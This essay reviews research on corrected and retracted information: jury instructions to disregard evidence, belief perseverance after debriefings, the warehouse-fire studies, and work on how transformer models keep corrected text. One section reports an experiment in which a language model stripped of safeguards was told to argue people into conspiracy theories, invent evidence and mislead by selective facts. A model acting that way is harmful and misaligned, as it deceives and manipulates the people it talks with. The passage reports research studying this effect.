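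Judges disregarded the confession even though it was relevant evidence of guilt, just as the privileged recording was relevant evidence about the contract. This is hard to explain if people disregard only what they think is worthless. Wistrich and colleagues observe that the judges' successes came in cases that directly involved constitutional rights. Judges may care more about those rights than about the other rules, or they may have a well-practised routine for such cases. The experiments can't separate these explanations, but they show that legal training is not generally enough to make judges disregard evidence. In an earlier experiment by Landsman and Rakos, barred evidence that a defendant had made repairs after an accident influenced judges about as much as it influenced ordinary adults.

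### When the instruction makes things worse

In one of the earliest jury experiments, Broeder (1959) played a recording of a car accident trial to 30 mock juries. Juries that learned the driver had no insurance awarded the injured passenger an average of $33,000, while those that learned he was insured awarded $37,000. When the judge told juries to disregard the fact that he was insured, the average was $46,000, so the instruction apparently led them to give that fact more weight.

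Broeder thought the fuss over the insurance had drawn jurors' attention to it. This much-cited example of an instruction backfiring rests on about ten juries per group, so a single award that was $90,000 higher would raise a group's average by about $9,000. The study also lacked a clean baseline, because the first group had heard that the driver was uninsured, which might have lowered its awards.

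One explanation for such results is reactance, the urge to restore one's freedom when someone tries to restrict it. In an experiment that Wistrich and colleagues cite, people who had supported a position largely reversed themselves after being told they had "no choice" but to agree with it. A juror who is sternly ordered to ignore something may feel more entitled to consider it. Wolf and Montgomery (1977) found that mock jurors ignored inadmissible police testimony unless the judge firmly admonished them to do so. Sklansky objects that the judge in their study gave a bizarre reason for excluding the testimony, which was that the police stakeout did not "legally extend" to what the officer had seen. Jurors might still follow an order that made sense. Reactance also cannot have been the dominant force in the wiretap experiment, because even the less successful instruction lowered the conviction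 rate from 79% to 55%.

Psychologists have also proposed that trying to suppress a thought keeps it in mind. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the problem starts earlier, with the lawyer's objection. An objection interrupts the trial just after the testimony, which may make the testimony more memorable. It also shows jurors that one side badly wants to keep the testimony from them, which implies that the testimony is important.

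To separate these possibilities, Wilson and colleagues added conditions that earlier experiments lacked. An objection made jurors rely more on incriminating testimony, whereas a random interruption made them rely on it less, so interruption alone can't explain the effect. The researchers conclude that an objection signals to jurors how much the testimony matters.

This complicates the usual measurements. In the wiretap experiment, the judge admitted the call "over the defendant's objection", so the 79% may include the effect of the objection as well as the call. If the conviction rate without an objection were 70%, the contamination effect of the call alone would be 46 points instead of 55, and the residual fraction after the warrant instruction would be 0.67 instead of 0.56. An experimenter who wants to know what the whole episode adds to the evidence should include jurors who hear it without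 any objection.

### Overcorrection, and four remedies at once

Some jurors overcorrect when told to disregard evidence. Sommers and Kassin (2001) found that people who enjoy thinking hard about problems were more likely than others to overcorrect for inadmissible testimony. Freedman and colleagues (1998) found that news coverage before a trial did not raise conviction rates, but coverage followed by a warning to disregard it lowered them slightly. This is what one would expect if jurors tried to correct for the coverage without knowing how much it had influenced them, since any correction is too large when there was no influence.

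A remedy should therefore be judged by how close it brings verdicts to the clean baseline, and a lower conviction rate is not always an improvement. This matters for the most ambitious recent attempt to help jurors, *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (2025). The researchers used the multiphase optimization strategy, a method for testing several components of a treatment together before assembling the best package. They chose four:

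- giving jurors a reason to be suspicious of the evidence
- giving them a substantive reason to disregard it
- having them commit to disregarding it
- having them advise future jurors

The first study tested all 16 combinations of the four remedies, with each remedy either present or absent. This design can reveal whether a remedy works only in combination with others, which testing each one separately would miss. The remedies reinforced each other, so the researchers put all four into the package. The second study tested the package in a hypothetical murder trial with four groups. One group never encountered the inadmissible evidence, one encountered it without an objection, one encountered it and received the standard instruction, and one encountered it and received both the instruction and the package. Jurors who received the package convicted significantly less often than those in the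 comparison groups.

The package is promising because it addresses both jurors' willingness and their ability to disregard evidence. A substantive reason gives them grounds to disregard it, and a commitment may make them less likely to treat the instruction as somebody else's order. But the second study had no group that received the package without the inadmissible evidence. Suspicion of one piece of evidence could spread to the rest of the prosecution's case, making jurors convict less often even if there were nothing to disregard. With the essay, a reminder to be fair could hide part of the note's effect in the same way. The method also relies on encouraging suspicion, which a judge can honestly do for a dubious witness but not for a clear recording whose only defect is a missing warrant.

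### Do instructions work well enough?

Sklansky thinks that lawyers and psychologists have been too quick to call these instructions useless. Jurors can't forget evidence on command, but they only have to leave it out of their reasons, which people do whenever they apply a rule that makes some facts count and others not. Sklansky also rejects the argument that jurors can't remove one piece of evidence because they have made it part of their story about the crime. Jurors revise their stories throughout a trial as new evidence arrives, so they may also be able to revise them when the judge tells them to disregard some of it.

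The experimental results are more mixed than their reputation suggests. Sklansky briefly summarizes 33 experiments. By a rough count, the instruction or objection backfired in five, failed in eleven, and had at least some success in the other seventeen, often only with certain jurors or certain evidence. One of the successes, a British study by Cornish and Sealy (1973), found that an instruction completely removed the influence of a previous conviction in both a rape case and a theft case. Later writers often reported that the instruction had worked in only one of the cases, or hardly at all.

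Sklansky argues that flaws in the experiments also make instructions look less effective than they are. Some researchers gave jurors instructions that would not have prevented the forbidden inference even if followed perfectly. In one experiment about a bank robbery, they told jurors to use the defendant's record only to help determine who had committed the robbery, which was the question the record was likely to bias. Other researchers concluded that instructions had no benefit because they found no statistically significant one, although their samples may have been too small to detect it.

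Most experiments also leave out deliberation, during which jurors can remind each other to disregard barred evidence. Kerwin and Shaffer (1994) found that an instruction to disregard evidence appeared wholly effective for jurors who deliberated but only partly effective for those who did not. Deliberation changed jurors' verdicts but not their private beliefs. When evidence is true but barred, the law requires only that jurors keep it from affecting their verdict. Steblay and colleagues had only four tests with deliberation, which also suggested that it helps jurors disregard evidence. However, an experiment by Hans and Doob in the 1970s found that deliberation increased the effect of the barred evidence.

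These points rule out the claim that instructions never work. Whether they work well enough depends on the standard. Because jury trials are imperfect anyway, Sklansky proposes asking whether the errors that remain after an instruction add much to the errors that would occur without it.

By that standard, the instruction about the inaudible recording did very well and the one about the warrant did badly. The warrant instruction removed 24 of the 55 percentage points that the call had added, but 31 more of every 100 defendants in that position would still be convicted than if the jurors had never learned of the call. Those errors all harm the defendant, whereas a jury's ordinary unpredictability can favour either side.

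The damage across all trials is probably smaller than such figures suggest, because experimenters often choose evenly balanced cases, in which one piece of evidence can easily change the verdict. In an experiment by Sue and colleagues (1973), an inadmissible recording influenced jurors when the other evidence was weak but had no effect when it was strong. This supports Sklansky's argument for the jury system as a whole, but inadmissible evidence can still harm a defendant in a close case.

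Sklansky also argues that some rules exist to influence conduct outside court. Excluding illegal recordings is meant to discourage the police from making them, and it can do that without removing every possible benefit. But in the wiretap experiment, the police would still have gained 31 percentage points by breaking the law. Sklansky notes that courts seldom rely on telling jurors to disregard illegally obtained evidence. A judge usually excludes it at a hearing before the trial, so the jurors never learn of it. Judges who decide cases alone have nobody to shield them in this way, and Wistrich and colleagues recommend that a judge who has supervised settlement talks should leave the trial to another judge.

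## What people keep believing after a debriefing or a correction

Jurors who keep using an illegal recording may simply disagree with the rule that bars it. Psychologists often deceive participants in experiments and must then debrief them, explaining what was false and why. These participants don't have the jurors' motive, because nobody is asking them to ignore something true. They also have little reason to doubt the retraction, since it comes from the people who invented the information. Even so, many go on believing what the false information led them to believe, which psychologists call belief perseverance.

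### Scores that meant nothing

In the classic demonstration, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, 1975) asked participants to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity. Participants' scores were unrelated to their answers. According to *Belief Perseverance*, a short web summary by Changing Minds, a third were told they had got 10 out of 25 right, a third 17 and a third 24.

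The experimenters then disclosed that they had fixed the scores in advance and assigned them at random. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) report in *Perseverance of Social Theories* that participants understood and accepted this. Yet the false scores still heavily influenced how participants rated their own ability and how well they expected to do at the task in future.

Ross and colleagues ran two experiments, with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. In the second, observers watched participants receive their scores and overheard the debriefing, and the observers' impressions of the participants also persisted afterward. An AI evaluator, like these observers, judges somebody else's work, so it matters that the effect doesn't depend on wanting to think well of oneself.

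A fuller version, called process debriefing, also explained belief perseverance, the tendency of an impression to outlast the evidence for it. This generally got rid of participants' false beliefs about their own ability, perhaps by helping them find and undo their own reasoning. But participants who had just heard that people keep believing false scores would also know which answer the experimenters wanted, and could give it without having changed their minds.

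An ordinary debriefing retracts a participant's score without discrediting the test. She can accept that her score of 24 was made up and still believe that the test measures social sensitivity and that she found it easy. McFarland and colleagues (2007) therefore asked whether perseverance depends on what the debriefing identifies as bogus. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) list that work among several attempts to improve on standard debriefings, which early research had found generally did not fully correct participants' beliefs. In their own experiment with 439 participants, Greenspan and Loftus found that a debriefing that named the specific misinformation eliminated its effect.

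Similarly, if the office says only that the plagiarism note was wrong, the judge model could still suppose that something about this student had attracted the office's attention. Explaining that the office confused two students would remove that reason for suspicion, because it would mean the office never had any reason to look at this one.

Even an improved debriefing can fail to undo a feeling. Miketta, in a doctoral dissertation on debriefing, found that the effects of false negative feedback could last a day or longer. In another experiment, fictitious players left some participants out of a virtual ball-tossing game. A "Revised Outcome Debriefing", supposedly the most effective kind, did not repair their mood, and the effects lasted for several hours. A person may fully accept that nobody snubbed her and still feel bad, much as the readers in the study by Cohen and colleagues still thought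 less of politicians whom a refutation had cleared.

### The reasons people supply themselves

Students have a personal stake in their score on a test of social sensitivity, but few would care about the question Anderson and colleagues chose, which was whether people who like taking risks make better firefighters.

Sixty Stanford students each received a booklet describing two firefighters, one successful and one a failure, with each man's answers to five dilemmas. Each dilemma offered a risky choice and a cautious one. In half the booklets the successful firefighter preferred the risky choices, and in the other half he preferred the cautious ones. The students then wrote a page explaining the relationship they had found between a firefighter's preference for risk and his success.

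Two thirds of them then read a debriefing, which explained that the researchers had made up the evidence, had randomly assigned each student a version, and did not know the true relationship themselves. Another ten students never saw the two cases and served as a baseline. In one measure, everyone predicted how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option in five new dilemmas. The table shows the average prediction for good firefighters minus the average for bad ones, in percentage points.

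| What the students had read | Not debriefed | Debriefed |
|---|---|---|
| The successful firefighter took risks | 41.8 | 31.7 |
| The successful firefighter was cautious | −10.9 | −5.5 |
| Neither case | 19.4 | – |

The risk-taking hero raised the prediction by 22.4 points over the clean baseline, and 12.3 of those points remained after the debriefing, a fraction of 0.55. The cautious hero lowered the prediction by 30.3 points, and 24.9 remained, a fraction of 0.82. These fractions are rough because each group had only 10 or 20 students. But with all three measures combined, the two debriefed groups still clearly disagreed, and the debriefing had not weakened their beliefs by more than chance could explain.

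It is surprising that the students kept their belief after learning that the two firefighters were invented, because two firefighters would be poor evidence even if they were real. The students understood the debriefing well enough to describe it accurately, and none of them suspected that it was another trick. They thought that the relationship in their booklet was the right one, so the debriefing seemed irrelevant. One student who had read about the risk-taking hero warned the researchers that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

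The researchers suspected that the belief survived because students had written explanations for it. A student might have argued that a good firefighter must be willing to run into a burning building or, with the other booklet, that a good firefighter weighs the dangers before acting. Both reasons sound sensible, and neither depends on the two cases the student read. Some students had written general reasons like these, while others had only restated the details of the cases. The belief survived the debriefing more strongly among those who had given general reasons.

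A second experiment, with another 60 students, tested this directly by asking only some of them for an explanation. It had no clean baseline, but the gap between the two versions of the story can be used instead, because a completely successful debriefing should reduce it to zero. On the same measure, the gap was 80.6 points among students who had no debriefing and wrote no explanation. Among debriefed students, it was 67.6 points (84% of that gap) if they had written an explanation first and 36.0 points (45%) if they had not. Belief perseverance can occur without a written explanation, but writing one makes it considerably worse. This fits the finding by Musolff and colleagues that a retracted recommendation had more remaining influence when it came with reasons.

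Anderson and colleagues are careful about calling this irrational. False evidence can lead someone to think of a real mechanism or remember a real firefighter, and either is a legitimate reason to change a belief. It is hard to say how much of any one student's change was justified. But the researchers assigned the booklets at random, and the true relationship can't be both more positive and more negative than students originally thought, so at least one group must have ended up further from the truth.

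This suggests that the timing of a correction may matter for AI evaluators. Suppose the office withdraws its note after the judge model has written a paragraph on why the essay looks copied. The paragraph might mention a sudden change of style or an unusually polished conclusion. The withdrawal doesn't contradict these observations, although the judge might never have looked for such signs without the note.

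### Argued into a conspiracy theory, then out of it

A debriefing can also refute the false claims one by one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this on people whom a language model had deliberately misled. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. In the first study, which had 1,092 participants, the model was a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence.

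Everyone the model had tried to persuade of a conspiracy theory then went through a two-stage debriefing. First they read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. Then they talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in it. Afterwards they rated their belief a third time.

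Average belief started at about 55, rose by 13.6 points in the misleading conversation and fell by 19.2 in the debriefing, ending 5.8 points below where it started. (The figures don't quite add up because the first includes a statistical adjustment.) A second study used the ordinary GPT-4o with its safeguards and found a similar result: belief rose by 11.9 points, fell by 15.4 and ended 3.2 below its starting level. One participant in that study began 49% confident that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. The misleading conversation raised this to 99%, and after the debriefing it was 10%.

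The starting level is the wrong baseline for judging whether this is overcorrection, just as the clean group was in the fact-check experiment by Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick. The debriefing also supplied new evidence against the theories, and an automated fact-check classed 91% of them as false. No group received that evidence without being misled first, but the model argued against the theory from the beginning with some participants. In the first study, their belief fell by 12.1 points, to about 43, whereas participants who were misled and then debriefed ended at about 49. In the second study, belief fell by 12.9 points when the model argued against the theory from the beginning and by 3.2 points when participants were misled and then debriefed.

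On that comparison, the misled participants still believed the theories 6 to 10 points more than they might have otherwise. This adjusted estimate of the lingering effect is only rough, because one kind of conversation attacked the whole theory and could use invented evidence, while the other rebutted particular claims.

The experiment also can't separate the effects of the debriefing's two stages, because participants didn't rate their belief between the written disclosure and the second conversation. The disclosure alone resembles the debriefings that failed in the 1970s, and the second conversation may have produced most of the effect. Participants gave their final ratings immediately afterward. They had all been unsure of the theory at first and had held their new belief for only minutes.

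In a third study, Costello and colleagues instructed the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, just 5.9% of its claims were clearly false, yet belief in the theory still rose by 4.6 points. The model could mislead by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A debriefing that rebutted only the false claims would leave most of the argument unanswered.

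### The warehouse fire

Corrections in the news are rarely so thorough. Often a later report just says that an earlier one was wrong. Psychologists study this kind of correction with a story about a warehouse fire. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert made the story famous in a 1994 article, after describing very similar experiments in two shorter papers.

Participants read short messages, one to a page, about a fire at a stationery warehouse, and may not turn back to earlier pages. The fire apparently starts with a short circuit in the wiring of a closet. A police investigator reports that the closet contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. In other messages, participants read about thick, oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. The same investigator then reports in a second message that the closet had been empty.

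After a ten-minute break, participants answer questions about the story. Some are factual, but the important ones require an inference, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" The researchers count the answers that fit the idea of carelessly stored paint and gas.

*Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992) showed the classic form of the continued influence effect in a study of 64 students. Those who read from the beginning that the closet was empty gave an average of 1.3 answers that relied on paint and gas being there. Those who first read about the paint and gas, and got the correction several messages later, gave 3.5. They had not overlooked the correction, because all of them mentioned it in the memory tests.

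One possible reason is that people draw conclusions as they read and can't find them all afterwards, like the students who kept their explanations about firefighters. Johnson and Seifert tested this by giving a third group the correction in the very next message, before smoke, explosions or fumes were mentioned. These students had almost no time to draw conclusions from the false report, yet they gave 4.0 answers based on it. Some of the influence must therefore arise after the correction, when people go back to information they have already learned is false, so correcting it promptly doesn't guarantee that they will stop using it.

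The story's mention of paint and gas seems to explain only part of why students brought them up. In Johnson and Seifert's (1993) *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, one group read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas and that the warehouse closet was empty. Most of these students remembered what the shop sold, but they gave only 1.13 answers involving paint and gas on average. Students who read that the materials were in the closet gave 3.88 such answers without a correction and 3.40 with one. If the shop group is the baseline, the correction removed only about a sixth of the effect.

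Generous scoring may have inflated these numbers. An answer could count if it mentioned carelessness, or if it mentioned the closet without saying that it was empty. When the researchers asked directly what had caused the fire, only 13.1% of all the students blamed the paint and gas, and the others named causes such as faulty wiring and arson. The inference questions seem to detect traces of the corrected information that a direct question misses, so tests of an AI evaluator should measure the verdict itself.

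### A gap in the story, or a correction that doesn't come to mind

Johnson and Seifert's own explanation is that readers keep relying on the false information because it explains parts of the story. Paint and gas account for the explosions and the fumes, whereas paper and envelopes don't. Readers who give up the paint and gas can no longer explain either. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, describe how people may then prefer a complete but incorrect account to a correct one with a gap.

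If so, a correction should work better when it supplies another explanation. Johnson and Seifert tested this on 81 students in a 1993 paper. Some students received the message about the empty closet together with a report that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums.

| Version of the story | Answers based on paint and gas | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|
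| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" and signs of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The correction alone had almost no effect. When students were given arson as an alternative explanation, the average fell most of the way to the level of students who had never read about paint and gas. But they still mentioned these materials about as often as before, so the false report was still part of their account of the fire.

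The experiment lacks an important comparison group of students who read about the paint, the gas and the signs of arson but never learn that the closet was empty. Petrol-soaked rags are good evidence of arson whatever was in the closet, and they might have drawn students' attention away from the paint even without a correction. The result shows that the correction and the evidence of arson work together, but not how much the correction contributed.

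Other psychologists emphasize memory. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, write that the false information stays in memory alongside its correction and competes with it. A question about toxic fumes can bring the paint to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort. If the person doesn't recall the correction, or recalls it too weakly, they answer as if it didn't exist.

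The high recall figures don't rule this out. Students remembered the correction when the researchers asked whether they had noticed any, but a question about fumes doesn't prompt them to recall it. The two explanations are also compatible, since information that fills a gap may come to mind more readily because it is useful. They suggest different remedies, which are to give people an alternative cause that fills the gap or to make the correction more memorable so that it is easier to retrieve.

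Mickelberg and colleagues tested part of the gap account using false information about a person instead of an event. Participants read 27 statements about a man named John, most of them mundane, such as "John likes to sing his favorite song in the car". One described bad behaviour, such as having an affair with his best friend's wife, and for some participants a later statement retracted it. Earlier experiments of this kind had often found that the retracted information had no continued influence. One suggested reason was that the bad behaviour was unconnected to anything else in the list, so retracting it left no gap. The researchers therefore added a connected statement, such as that John and his wife had met with a marriage therapist.

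If a connection to the rest of the story were what mattered, the retracted affair should now have kept influencing people's impression of John. In three experiments, each with a different accusation, the retracted accusation still influenced their impression in one, and people discounted it fully in the other two. Such a connection is therefore not enough to produce the effect reliably.

People's existing beliefs may also affect whether a correction works. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a false diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression kept affecting how people saw a patient after a clear retraction. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that the diagnosis fitted an existing stigma. They also describe a study by Thorson in which a retracted claim about a politician's donations from a convicted felon kept its influence only among supporters of the opposing party.

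The result can also depend on how often people are asked for a rating. In a previous study by Mickelberg's group, participants rated John repeatedly as they read, and none of the four experiments found any continued influence. People who rate repeatedly tend to give more weight to the latest information, which here included the retraction. In the new experiments, participants gave one rating at the end. A judge model can likewise score an essay each time a new document arrives or only once after reading everything.

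### Remedies and their limits

Supplying an alternative cause has the best support in the warehouse experiments, but the alternative has to be true. An investigator who knows only that the closet was empty can't honestly offer arson instead. The alternative also has to explain what the false claim explained. If the plagiarism note had seemed to explain an unusually polished conclusion, the matching report with another student's name on it would show how the office made its mistake, but not why the conclusion is so polished. An earlier draft by the same student might explain the polish.

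*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that people relied less on retracted information, though it still influenced them, if they had read a detailed description of the continued influence effect before seeing the information. This resembles process debriefing, except that people get the explanation in advance. To give such a warning, someone would have to know that a correction might be coming, and an office that expected to withdraw a note would presumably not send it.

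According to the memory account, repeating a correction should help, because people can more easily retrieve a correction they have read several times. Laurent and colleagues include repetition among the strategies that help, based on a 2011 experiment by Ecker and others. That experiment also used the warehouse fire, and also found that the misinformation still had some influence after a correction.

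A credible corrector is not enough to undo a false belief, though credibility seems to help, since people have no reason to give up a belief on the word of somebody they distrust. In the warehouse story, the same police investigator made the false report and corrected it, so anyone who believed him about the paint had equal reason to believe him that the closet was empty. In the firefighter experiments, the debriefing came from an even more authoritative source, the people who had invented the evidence. Readers accepted these corrections but did not fully apply them, and that problem needs a different remedy from disbelief.

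### How well the findings have held up

The early warehouse experiments had only about 20 students per group and found very large effects. Laurent and colleagues repeated one of the experiments from the 1994 article online, in French, with 44 people. Participants divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six questions, instead of writing their own answers. Those who had read the false report and its correction gave an average of 21.7 points out of 60 to answers involving paint and gas. Those who had read only that the closet was empty gave 15.8, close to the 15 expected from an even split.

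The effect therefore appeared again, but at less than half its original size (0.69 standard deviations, compared with 1.52). With so few participants, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.08 and 1.29. No group read the false report without a correction, so we can't calculate a residual fraction from this experiment.

Laurent and colleagues describe two experiments from an earlier replication by Connor Desai and Reimers (2019), which used a different control group. This group read the correction, that "a closet reportedly containing cans of oil paint and gas cylinders" had really been empty, without first reading the false report. It is equivalent to the clean-plus-correction arm of the essay test. These participants referred to the paint and gas just as often as those who had read both the false report and the correction.

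The adjusted residue was therefore about zero. Connor Desai and Reimers still interpreted the results as continued influence, because a correction that mentions the paint and gas also exposes readers to the idea. Laurent and colleagues reply that people might think of such materials without prompting, and that the lack of a difference could equally mean the correction worked. They add that participants in the 2019 experiments had to spend at least ten seconds on each message, which may have led them to take in the correction more thoroughly.

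The dispute also affects the original experiments, because their control groups never read a correction. The correction's wording could have produced some of the influence that researchers attributed to the false report. The wording is unlikely to explain all of that influence in general, since Prike and colleagues still found some when they compared it with a correction alone.

Laurent and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), which found that corrections don't completely remove the influence of false information. They describe the remaining effect across the literature as generally small, though it varies with the circumstances. Another meta-analysis, by Walter and Murphy (2018), found that corrections moderately reduce belief in false information. So the typical correction works fairly well, and the warehouse story, in which a bare denial had almost no effect,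 is an unusually hard case.

The evidence is weaker still for backfire effects, in which a correction leaves people believing a false claim more than they would have without it. One reason a correction might backfire is that it usually has to repeat the claim, which could make the claim more familiar or introduce it to people who had never heard it. But in the four-arm experiments by Prike and colleagues and by Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, a correction on its own made people rely on the false claim less, at least when tested straight away.

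The warehouse students who got a bare denial mentioned paint and gas slightly more often than those who got no correction, 3.71 times against 3.47, but a difference that small means little with about 20 students in each group, and the same students gave slightly fewer answers based on the false report. Average belief fell sharply in the conspiracy experiments, although a backfire might have seemed likely there because the debriefing contradicted a belief people had just acquired. When jurors gave evidence more weight after an instruction, as in Broeder's experiment, the judge had ordered them to ignore it without telling them that it was false.

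## How a language model stores and reuses text that has been corrected

When people keep using a false report after it has been corrected, psychologists have to infer from their answers whether the report filled a gap in their understanding of events or they didn't recall the correction. If a language model's developer has published its weights, researchers can examine the model's internal activations to see what remains of a false sentence after the correction.

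Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token into a long list of numbers, called its state, and passes the state through a stack of layers. At each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens. The model computes a query from the current token and compares it with a key stored for each earlier token. The better the match, the more of that earlier token's stored content the model adds to the current token's state. After the last layer, the model uses the state of the latest token to assign a probability to every possible next token.

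Information flows only forwards through the text. In the essay example, the judge model computes the states of the words in the plagiarism note from the note itself and whatever came before it. The model stores these states, and the withdrawal can't alter them. This is true even if the school submits the note and the withdrawal together, because the text that can influence a token's state depends on the token's position, not on when it arrived. The withdrawal can only change what the model computes from that point on, including the verdict.

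Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, show how a model retrieves stored information. They gave Llama-3-70B short stories in which, for example, one character fills a bottle with beer and another fills a cup with coffee, then asked what the second character believed the cup contained. Just before the model answered "coffee", they replaced its internal state with one from a different story, where the right answer was "tea" and tea was the first drink mentioned. When they made the swap in the middle layers, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. At that stage the state evidently held a pointer to the first drink, which the model then followed in the original story. When they made the swap in later layers, the model answered "tea", because the swapped-in state already contained the drink itself.

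A model could still keep an up-to-date summary of the facts as it reads, so that it never needed to consult the old ones. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of such a summary. Models were given a list of the objects in seven boxes, followed by changes such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and had to list the contents of one box. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect facts in the models' internal states. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes detected whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, but identified which of the seven boxes an object was in less than 30% of the time. The model gathered the relevant information only when it was asked about a box.

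The model also attached a kind of tag to the name of a removed object instead of erasing the object. The tag made the model less likely to mention that object later, whichever box the question was about. If the hat was in Box 3, an instruction to remove the hat from Box 0 should have changed nothing. But CodeLlama-13B then omitted the hat when listing the contents of Box 3 in 84% of cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. If retractions work in a similar way, they could cause overcorrection. An office that withdrew its note about one essay might also weaken the effect of a sound note about another.

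### A meeting moved from Thursday to Monday

The architecture keeps the false sentence available, but the model may not use it. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested whether it does with 200 short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The texts followed ten templates, which also covered facts such as an object's location or a person's job. Each text was followed by an unfinished sentence, in this example "To confirm, the meeting is on", and Ding measured how probable the model made Thursday compared with Monday.

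A model might favour Thursday simply because the word had just appeared. The control text therefore replaced the first sentence with "The dinner is on Thursday", which mentions the same day but says nothing false about the meeting. The pull of the old value is the difference between the two texts:

pull = log(odds of Thursday after the correction) − log(odds of Thursday in the control)

This resembles the adjusted residue, on a logarithmic scale. The information was false, and the correction was stronger than a bare retraction because it gave the true day. Even so, eight of nine open models showed a pull of between 0.6 and 2.3 nats towards the old value. A pull of *x* nats multiplies the odds of the old value against the correct one by e to the power *x*, so the false statement raised those odds to about 1.8 to 10 times their level in the control. The ninth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, overcorrected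 and made the old value about nine times less likely.

A pull can be strong without changing the model's answer. Suppose the odds of Thursday against Monday are 1 to 1,000 in the control. A tenfold pull raises them to 1 to 100, and the model still answers Monday about 99% of the time. The same pull would matter far more in a close decision. If a withdrawn accusation multiplied the odds of failure by ten, a judge model that was otherwise equally likely to pass or fail an essay would fail it 91% of the time. However, Ding's models were completing a sentence about a meeting, which is easier than grading an essay, so the size of the pull may be different when a model grades.

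### Where the old value comes from

Ding then blocked attention between chosen parts of the text to find out how the old value reached the answer. In one test, the model could not attend to the false statement while producing the answer, but it could while processing the text in between, including the correction. In another, it could not attend to the false statement while processing any later text. The table gives the percentage of the pull towards the old value that remained in the eight models that had one.

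| Model | Odds of old value multiplied by | Pull left when only the answer is cut off | Pull left when all later text is cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.2 | 110% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.0 | 164% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.8 | 134% | −6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 9.6 | 208% | −3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.8 | 112% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.9 | 16% | 113% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.5 | 48% | −20% |
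| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.8 | −302% | 290% |

In the first five models, cutting the answer off from the false statement did not reduce the old value's pull, but cutting off all the later text almost removed it. The old value must therefore have reached the answer through the text in between. This is possible because the model computes the states of the correction from context that includes the false statement, so the states of "The meeting is on Monday" can carry information about Thursday. In the same way, a judge model could pick up the accusation from the withdrawal without going back to the note.

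In the last three models, the answer seems to have drawn directly on the false statement, since cutting the answer off from that statement at least halved the pull. But the evidence for these models is messier. In Qwen2.5-7B, cutting off all the later text should have removed the direct route too, yet the full pull came back. The percentages for Qwen2.5-32B are extreme partly because its initial pull was so small.

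If the problem is that the model reads the false statement before learning that it is false, a warning placed before the statement should help. Ding tested this by putting the label "Mistake:" before the statement. In six of the nine models, this label made the old value less likely than a later correction did. The typical difference was modest, about 0.4 nats, or a factor of 1.5 in the odds, but in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it was 2 nats, or nearly eightfold. Two models did clearly better with the later correction, and one showed almost no difference. Ding gives no margins of error for this comparison, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

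A further test suggests that changing how the model encodes the false statement is not the main way early labelling helps. Ding copied the model's states for the statement's words from the text with the advance label into the text with the later correction. If the pull came from the model storing the statement "as true", the swap should have removed it, but 72% to 113% of the pull remained. This result contradicts the prediction Ding made before the data came in, but it fits the blocking tests, in which most models carried the old value through the later text.

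### A sentence that changes its meaning halfway

In another of Ding's experiments, the early states did turn out to be responsible. The sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" leads readers to think that the man hunted the deer, until "ran" shows that the deer is the subject of a new clause. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence. After reading one, people who complete another sentence aloud are slightly more likely to give the verb a direct object, as if the abandoned reading were still active.

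Language models do the same. Ding tested 22 of them on the main set of sentences, and on average the abandoned reading had about three quarters as much influence as a sentence in which the man did hunt the deer. When Ding replaced the states of "the deer" with states from a version where a comma had prevented the misreading, almost all of this influence vanished in the two largest models tested, which had 32 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Replacing the states of the words after "the deer", which the model had computed with the correct reading available, didn't reduce the influence.

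So a model can keep using an interpretation that later words have ruled out, even though the states it computed after those words contain the right one. Interpreting a sentence's grammar is very different from judging an accusation of plagiarism, and nobody tells the model that its first reading of the sentence was wrong. In both cases, though, later text doesn't rewrite earlier states, and which states the model then uses varies with the model and the material.

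All nine models in the correction experiment were open, with at most 70 billion parameters, because Ding needed exact probabilities and access to the models' internal states. The models also had to continue the text without reasoning first. A model that could write "the meeting was moved, so the answer is Monday" would put the correct value into its own context before answering.

### Many old values against one new one

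Stronger models given room to reason can still get this wrong if the history is complicated. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied values that change over time, such as a user's preferred diet or the contents of a storage slot. The old values are outdated rather than false, but the model similarly has to use the latest statement and ignore the earlier ones.

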